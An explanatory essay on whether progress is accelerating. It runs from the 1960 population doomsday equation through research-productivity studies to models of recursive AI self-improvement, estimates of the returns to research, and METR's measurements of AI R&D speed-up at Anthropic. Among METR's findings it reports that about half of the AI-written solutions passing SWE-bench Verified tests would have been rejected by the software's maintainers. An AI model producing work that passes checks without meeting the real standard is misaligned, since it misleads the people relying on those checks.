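Their best estimate of when T reaches zero and population becomes infinite was late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They chose Friday 13 November. The equation differed from the historical estimates by only about 7% on average, and the date it predicted was fairly stable. They calculated that Napoleon, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years.

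According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe that population would become infinite. He wanted to draw attention to population growth, and his paper recommended a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to just over two children.

The next table compares the equation with approximate actual population.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
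| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For almost three decades, world population was higher than the equation predicted. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists the follow-up papers on his website, including "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. By then, the growth rate had peaked about twenty years earlier. The equation required growth of 2.5% a year in 1987, but actual growth was about 1.8%. Anyone who compared only the population totals would have missed the break in the trend long after it happened.

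*End of the world in 2026?* dates the escape from doomsday to around 2000 and argues that the equation failed because it left out finite resources. But birth rates fell first and furthest in rich countries, where food was plentiful. Rising living standards, which Kremer and Modis both give as the cause, explain the fall better. Legal limits on births explain little of it, because only China imposed them nationwide, and it had about a fifth of the world's people.

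The equation fitted two thousand years of data and then failed because people changed their behaviour. The team had attributed the acceleration partly to better communication, but population growth slowed even as satellites, cheap telephone calls and the internet continued to improve communication.

### More researchers for the same progress

The number of researchers kept growing after population growth slowed, so invention could still have accelerated. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by dividing progress into two parts:

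growth rate of the technology = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures how fast each technology improved and how much research went into it. It divides research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers to get the number of skilled researchers the money could have employed, because a simple headcount would treat a junior assistant and a leading scientist as equal. Research productivity is the rate of improvement divided by this number of skilled researchers.

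The density of computer chips kept growing by about 35% a year, but by the mid-2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity, the growth rate per researcher, declined in farming and medicine. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every thirteen years, so the country had to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate. According to the science blog Nintil, later researchers who used the same method outside the United States also found a decline.

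Percentages are the right measure for the question of acceleration, but the result depends on using them. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so doubling it meant adding 2,300 more, while doubling a modern chip means adding billions. Measured by the number of transistors added, each researcher now achieves far more than in 1971.

Another objection is that measures of a single technology can miss progress. Chip designers may have worked on lower power use or better graphics, which density doesn't measure. Research on a mature product can also become less productive while new products take its place. The figures for the whole economy partly address this objection because they include new products, but they depend on national statistics, which measure quality imperfectly.

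According to this research, chip density grew exponentially at a fairly steady rate because the industry kept adding researchers, although Moore's law is often cited as an example of accelerating change. If the number of researchers had stayed the same, progress would have slowed.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones offered one reason why research gets harder in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). People are born knowing nothing, so each generation must learn much of what earlier generations found before it can add anything. As knowledge accumulates, people must study for longer or learn a narrower field, and specialists need larger teams to cover the same range of knowledge.

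Jones found all three changes in American patent records. The age at which inventors received their first patent rose by a little over half a year per decade. Inventors also came to work in larger teams and move between fields less often. In separate work, he found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors made their great discoveries rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

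Longer training leaves researchers fewer years for original work. A researcher who starts at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 years. Training until 30 cuts that to 35 years, a loss of an eighth. The real loss may be larger, because researchers once had less to learn and could do important work in their twenties, and starting later has not made researchers more productive in old age.

Some of the delay may come from universities demanding more qualifications rather than from the amount there is to learn. New theories can also lighten the burden by replacing old ones. Jones and the economist Bruce Weinberg found that physicists did their prize-winning work at unusually young ages during the development of quantum mechanics in the 1920s and 1930s, when much of the older knowledge became less relevant. Even so, the burden is a reason to doubt that spreading information must speed up invention, because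 getting a textbook faster doesn't make it quicker to understand.

### When fields fill up with papers

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Johan Chu and James Evans, 2021) found signs that too much information can slow progress. The study analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to see whether new ideas replace old ones faster in fields that publish more.

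In years when a field published more papers, already famous papers received a disproportionate share of citations, and the list of the field's most-cited papers changed less from year to year. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. New papers in large fields were also less likely to ever become highly cited.

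Chu and Evans suggest that readers who cannot keep up with new papers rely on well-known ones. They cite the same classics as their colleagues, and reviewers judge new work by how it relates to those classics. A good new idea can gain readers gradually in a small field as people tell one another about it, but in a crowded field hundreds of other papers arrive before this can happen.

This reverses the order of events in the four-step claim. Readers fall behind first, and their limited attention then slows the turnover of ideas. It also supports the worry, raised in the First World War study, that extra papers can make the best ones harder to find.

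Citations only partly show which ideas matter, though. Researchers in a large field may keep citing the same papers because they are correct and everyone builds on them. Fields also get older as they grow, so the effects of age and size are hard to separate. Chu and Evans make a good case that large fields change their central papers more slowly, but a weaker case that this slows technological change.

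### Are discoveries less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) asked a related question in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. A disruptive paper makes earlier work less relevant, while a consolidating one builds on it. To tell them apart, they used an index based on later citations. Suppose that, within five years of a paper's publication:

- 60 later papers cite it but none of its references;
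- 20 cite both the paper and its references;
- 20 cite only the references.

The index subtracts the second number from the first and divides by the total, which gives (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.4. It runs from −1 for complete consolidation to 1 for complete disruption.

Across 45 million papers, average disruptiveness fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and it also fell sharply for patents. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant. So even on the original figures, science produced about as many breakthroughs as before, though they made up a much smaller share of a growing literature.

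Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) questioned the index. They pointed out that a paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, because the index can't count citations to references that are missing from the database. Such gaps are common in records of older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was. When Holst's team removed these papers, most of the decline disappeared. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after they account for the problem.

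Alexander Petersen and colleagues (2024) found another bias. Reference lists have become longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite something that an earlier one also cited. This lowers the index even if science hasn't changed. The decline in disruptiveness is therefore much less certain than the decline in research productivity, which doesn't depend on how scientists cite one another.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

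If technology were accelerating in ways that mattered to the whole economy, the acceleration should be visible in productivity data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looks for early signs of this in American data. He defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year.

Computing alone can't bring this about. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, but people also need food, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, especially workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, businesses that get cheaper computers replace so much labour that they spend a growing share of their money on computing, and the fastest-improving part of the economy becomes a larger part of the whole. If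 it is below 1, the parts that improve slowly take a growing share and hold back the rest.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes information capital (computers, software and similar equipment) 10% more effective each year. Because the economy uses information capital to make more of it, growth keeps rising and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rise very fast, although workers receive a shrinking share of total income.

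He then listed signs that should appear beforehand and checked them in US figures up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | No |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes, but about a century away at that pace |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No |
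| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, but more than a century away |
| Faster productivity growth outside information technology, which would suggest that official figures miss gains | No |

He estimated the dates by extending trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of all income. In the United States, capital's share was around 40% and rising by less than half a percentage point a year, so it would reach 80% in about 2100.

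Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His tests are good evidence that the economy had not begun to accelerate by 2015. They are weaker evidence about when a singularity would occur, because straight-line projections are a poor guide to a process that is assumed to speed up. In the simulation, growth stays ordinary for decades and then rises steeply. The data also end before language models became useful to most businesses.

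His longest series measures growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by more workers or capital. In the United States, this growth sped up from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and slowed sharply after 1970, to about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. By this measure, progress was slower in the decades when personal computers and the internet spread than in the 1950s.

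Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and by about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In February 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the Financial Times that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, and thought AI was starting to contribute. But he made the estimate before the full year's output figures were available, and productivity growth often jumps for a year and then falls back. Even if it stays at 2.7%, it will only roughly match the average from 1947 to 1973 and will still be far below 20%.

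### What if researchers no longer have to be people?

Most of these slowdowns depend on limits that apply to humans. Scott Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that AI could restart Kremer's cycle of people and ideas by turning money into researchers. A company that profits from AI could buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them, without waiting for children to grow up.

AI researchers could speed up growth a lot even if ideas keep getting harder to find. If research productivity halves every thirteen years, a country needs twice as many researchers after thirteen years to keep growth steady, and four times as many to double its growth rate. No country could keep quadrupling its human researchers every thirteen years for long, but a country with enough chips and electricity could do so with AI researchers.

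AI could also reduce the burden of knowledge. Every human scientist has to learn their subject from the beginning, whereas a company can train an AI system once and run many copies of it. These copies could search a crowded field more thoroughly than any person, but they could also write many more papers for people to sort through.

Nordhaus similarly distinguishes AI from earlier inventions. Steam and electricity made human work more productive without replacing the intelligence behind it. An airline that needs one pilot per flight instead of two doubles its output per pilot, but if it needs no pilots, the supply of pilots no longer limits how much it can fly. If AI can replace human intelligence in research, the record since 1960 is a poor guide to how fast research could go.

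It remains a useful guide to how hard the problems are. An AI doing research would still have to find improvements in fields where people have already made the easier ones, and it would have to wait for the same chemical reactions and clinical trials. More researchers would raise the growth rate only if their number grew faster than research productivity fell.

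## Could AI that improves AI cause a rapid takeoff?

In 1965, I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that the argument relies on repetition, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and so on.

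Good did not say how much better each machine would be than the last. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, which designs one that is 2.5% better. If the gains keep halving, the machines can design successors forever without becoming more than about 21% better than the first.

Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for this process, in which AI contributes to building better AI, which then contributes more. Some reserve the term for AI that works without people, but Ord also uses it when people still do almost all of the work. By his definition, recursive self-improvement can lead to an explosion, just speed up progress by some multiple, or fizzle out.

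### Researchers that can be copied

When one copy of an AI system finds something useful, its developers can store the finding where every other copy can read it, or train the next version on it. Thousands of copies can then start work with that finding.

AI that improves AI nearly eliminates the delay between a discovery and its next use. But shorter delays help only up to a point, so the number of researchers probably matters more. Each turn of Kremer's cycle of people and ideas took at least a generation. AIs that do research could multiply much faster, because better software lets the same chips run more copies. If developers halve the computing power each copy needs, chips that ran 10,000 copies can run 20,000 as soon as the new software is ready.

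In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research. They expect that companies could soon run at least a hundred times as many automated researchers as there are leading human researchers today. Progress would then be faster than it is now, but it might not keep accelerating, because a larger workforce might raise the speed of progress only once.

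### A model of the feedback loop

Eth and Davidson assume that the amount of hardware stays fixed, so all progress has to come from software, which they define as everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. They call an explosion under these conditions a software intelligence explosion.

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI does with a given amount of computing power, and L for research labour. The model, which adapts Charles Jones's work on economic growth, is

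growth rate of A = constant × L^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, because they often duplicate each other's work, doubling their number raises the rate by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers can improve it further.

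While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, L grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The ratio of the two,

r = λ ÷ β,

is the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of the automated workforce more than pays for the next.

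Suppose that β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 4 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. That is about 13% less time if r = 1.2, the same time if r = 1, and about 23% more time if r = 0.7.

| r | Length of the sixth doubling | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 months | 15 months | 23 months | 29 months |
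| 1 | 4 months | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 0.7 | 11 months | 32 months | 10 years | 91 years |

At r = 1.2, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity after about 31 months. But after one year, efficiency has doubled three times if r is 1.2 or 1, and twice if r is 0.7.

While r determines whether growth accelerates, β affects how quickly it accelerates. If r is still 1.2 but β is 0.5, each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after about 60 months instead of 31.

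### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if research input has grown by 10% a year and r is 2, efficiency should have grown by about 20% a year.

Eth and Davidson gathered measurements of how fast AI efficiency has improved. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For systems that play the board game Go, it doubled every 4 months. For training language models, the best estimate of the doubling time was 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14. Judging by the falling price of running these models, it was about 4 months, although some of that fall came from cheaper hardware. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time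 of 6 months.

Research input is harder to define, but the number of staff at leading laboratories is one rough measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that this number has grown about 2.4 times a year, doubling in just under ten months. With efficiency doubling every 6 months, r comes to about 1.6. But the 5-to-14-month interval for language models puts r anywhere from 1.9 down to 0.7, so this uncertainty alone leaves open whether progress would accelerate.

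Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, compares his estimate of r with earlier ones, including those in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ege Erdil and colleagues made another estimate from the history of chess programs.

| Source | Software studied | Central estimate of r | Range |
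|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Ho and Whitfill say that work on this question has used flawed data and models, and they attribute the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence.

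Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Laboratories have gained chips as well as staff, so a calculation that counts only staff attributes to them progress that the chips made possible, and r comes out too high. Efficiency measures also miss many new abilities. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold helpful conversations. Nobody knows how many doublings of efficiency that change was equivalent to, and leaving it out makes r too low.

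### Do diminishing returns rule out an explosion?

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that an intelligence explosion is unlikely because AI research has diminishing returns. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

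However, diminishing returns don't rule out a rapid takeoff, because the model already includes them. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero. The speed of takeoff depends on whether this difficulty grows faster than the automated workforce.

Research productivity can fall steeply even when r is high, as happened with computer chips. According to Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip density grew by about 35% a year while the number of researchers grew by only about 7%, which implies that r was about 5. If the number of chip researchers had grown as fast as chip density, progress would have accelerated sharply.

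Diminishing returns are a bigger problem if they get worse over time. AI systems may first find many easy improvements that people never had time to look for, and then run out of them. Some kinds of improvement also have a limit. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's potential speed, better code can at most double the program's speed. Researchers can't detect such a limit from past growth rates if they haven't reached it yet.

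### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Josh You, of the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its products, and the rest went to experiments. If a laboratory had a million automated researchers but no extra chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

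How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose the two count equally, so that doubling both doubles research effort but doubling just one raises it by only 41%. If r is 1.2 when both grow, it falls to 0.6 when only thinking grows, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, using data from AI companies on changes in their relative prices. Their estimates ranged from almost no substitution to easy substitution. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. A cheaper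 option would be to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If that need falls by half, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. The number of experiments would then grow along with the number of automated researchers, and the limit might not hold back progress.

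Using AI to improve AI works best if small, cheap experiments show what will work in the largest models. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that they often may not. The researchers estimated that better algorithms improved training efficiency by about 1.5 times a year at small scale, but 2.5 times a year at the scale of the leading models. Some improvements may therefore help only when companies also use more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which even brilliant new algorithms would soon stop making AI more capable until somebody built more chips.

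Davidson and Houlden allowed for part of this problem by simulating software progress with a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. They still guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into less than one.

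### Training runs take time

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips may need months to train each new generation of AI. If training takes three months, the laboratory can produce at most four generations a year, however many automated researchers it has.

Eth and Davidson argue that laboratories could shorten this delay as algorithms improve. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model, the same chips can train it in about half the time. But a laboratory that uses the saved computation to shorten training cannot also use it to train a larger model, so each improvement would be somewhat smaller.

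This delay, the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once, is central to Ord's paper. He calls it the generation time. Models like Eth and Davidson's usually treat improvement as continuous, as if AI could use each tiny gain immediately to make the next. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how a rapid takeoff could happen. Suppose AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, which fits infinitely many doublings into four years.

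If the generation time stays fixed, ability remains finite at every date, though it can still grow much faster than exponentially. Suppose an AI system's ability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, measured per three months. If growth is continuous, ability reaches infinity after three months. If the system instead needs three months to build each successor, and each step adds the square of the current ability, ability is 2 after three months, 6 after six, 42 after nine and 1,806 after a year. Three months later it is over 3 million.

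Ord therefore thinks accelerating growth is much easier to achieve than growth that heads for infinity. He doubts that generation times can become arbitrarily short, because some steps need a minimum amount of time. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but fast loops like this improve only a small part of the whole system. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines may take decades.

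He describes a plausible path in which AI first shortens the generation time, so progress accelerates. Once the generation time cannot fall any further, growth becomes exponential at a much higher rate than before. It levels off when AI approaches a limit, which could come from the available hardware, algorithms or training data rather than from intelligence itself.

A takeoff could be rapid even without the accelerating phase. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

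### Tasks that resist automation

If AI can do most research tasks but not all, the remaining tasks can limit how fast research goes. Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the tasks instantly, and all the human researchers move to the remaining tenth. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, it can go at most ten times as fast as before.

The ceiling is higher if extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others. With the amount of substitution Tadepalli assumes, his formula gives a ceiling of about 370 times the original speed. In either case, once progress reaches the ceiling, it can go faster only if AI takes over more of the tasks humans still do.

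Tadepalli argues that standard models miss this problem because they treat many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In these models, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford.

His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

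In this model, progress can keep accelerating even though AI research is never fully automated, as long as the share of tasks done by people shrinks fast enough.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. From METR's timings of people doing 96 tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After three doublings, about 6% of the original human work would remain.

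He then calculates r separately for each kind of improvement. His estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, as shown in the table above. Both estimates are above 1, though the one for efficiency is only slightly above. When he drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges, both values of r were above 1 in 49% of them.

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose, and the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could stop an explosion even if both conditions hold. His finding that efficiency is probably the tighter constraint is more useful. Efficiency had the lower r in 80% of the combinations. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with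 the fastest.

The capability estimate is large, but it is less secure than it looks. METR's tasks mostly involve software, while real research also requires choosing good questions, which is harder to time or score. Ord warns that a time horizon could even become infinite without AI matching people at everything. An infinite horizon would only mean that the system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

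### Is the feedback already self-sustaining?

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all the research. A team led by Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, asks whether AI's current, partial contribution is already enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or computing power.

They multiply the strengths of three links:

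1. how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises;
2. how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms are more efficient;
3. how much research effort rises when AI is more capable.

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates.

For the first link, they take algorithmic efficiency and research effort as both tripling each year, which gives a strength of 1. This is the same ratio as r. For the second, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, combined from many standard tests. A model's score rises by about 4.5 points each time its effective compute doubles, where effective compute means computing power adjusted upward for better algorithms. In the units of their formula, the strength of this link is 6.5. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is then

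1 × 6.5 × (rise in research effort per ECI point) > 1,

so each extra point must raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. For the feedback to sustain itself, switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured the third link directly. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

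At 9%, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose something raises research effort by 10%. The resulting better algorithms eventually make AI about 0.6 ECI points more capable, which raises research effort by nearly another 6%. The next round adds about 3%, and each later round adds less.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, each point added about 4%. AI may also speed up individual engineers more than research as a whole, because research depends on computing power too.

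Other uncertainties could push the result the other way. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. If everything else is unchanged, that lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, which is below the 9% estimate. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, so it could hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the last four points, accounting for half of the fourfold gain, the latest figure would be above 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the contribution of each point is increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

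Their calculation also leaves out the revenue from better AI, which companies can spend on more chips and data to improve AI further. This loop is slower because companies have to build data centres, but it could relieve some shortages of computing power. Local opposition hinders construction, and led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

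Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to some kinds of work. AI improves most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code faster or proving theorems. Those abilities could speed up AI research without making AI much better at work that is harder to judge. Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics closely enough for AI to master it in the same way. If he is right, but the same is not true of other work, laboratories could make very rapid progress while much of the economy changed slowly.

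People may also fail to notice when the feedback becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, just as an epidemic starts with only a few cases. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1 if companies are spending much more on chips.

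Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion will or won't happen, because the feedback may later strengthen or weaken. Measured feedback strength above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but weaker evidence if the feedback depends on a few kinds of improvement that AI could soon exhaust.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, thinks that debates about recursive self-improvement mix up two processes. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of itself. Railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ball thinks this has never happened.

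Ball sees plenty of evidence, including METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, that weak recursion is growing quickly. He sees almost no evidence of strong recursion, since people still appear to choose the goals and set many of the tasks. He wants laws to keep people in control of AI development but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI.

The distinction is useful for questions about control, but not for predicting how fast progress will be. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate without limit even under weak recursion, where people still do some of the research. An AI system that designed its successors entirely by itself would make slower and slower progress if r were below 1. Ball expects that weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than it ever has.

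## Is AI progress speeding up now?

Most evidence on the current pace of AI progress comes from two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. In November 2026, METR added evidence from an eleven-week study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

### What the two measures show

Individual AI tests rarely last long enough to show a trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get nearly full marks on a new test, and that researchers can't compare those scores with scores on the harder test that replaces it.

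The ECI avoids this problem by putting many tests on one scale. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that gives each AI system an ability and each test a difficulty, and the gap between the two predicts the system's score. Systems that have taken both an old test and a new one make it possible to compare the difficulty of the two tests. One point on the index has no natural meaning, but Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute gives a rough conversion. A straight line on the index therefore represents exponential growth in effective compute, and a steepening line represents acceleration.

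Epoch AI calculated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. At 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute, that is equivalent to a doubling every 3.6 months. In September 2026, Epoch AI put growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. By this measure, the leading models were improving faster than in 2023, but the rate had stopped rising.

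METR's time horizons instead measure AI systems by how long the same tasks take skilled people. In the first version, the tasks ranged from software steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 4 hours at 80%.

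METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the new pace at about tenfold a year. METR's January table showed horizons doubling every 89 days since 2024, or growing about 17-fold a year, but a correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, or growing about sevenfold a year.

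According to *METR Time Horizons*, the pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies have recently expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developers reward successful attempts. Once this uses a large share of their computing budgets, they can no longer expand it so much faster than the rest of their computing.

METR can't tell from its current tasks whether that slowdown has begun. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and the strongest models now complete most of its tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. It could make longer tasks, but someone would have to spend days on each one to time it.

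Both measures also favour work that a computer can mark. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 review of recent AI solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. High scores can therefore overstate how useful a system is, but they exaggerate the rate of progress only if the gap between scores and usefulness is growing.

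### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public measures miss the models that companies have built but not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, includes some of these models.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says their combined effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

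METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a clear test of success.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on LessWrong, gives the new rate as 29 points a year, which implies that the old rate was about 15.

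Data from three unreleased models raised the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* calls them Models 2, 3 and 4, the names METR was given, and reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because METR added data from newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

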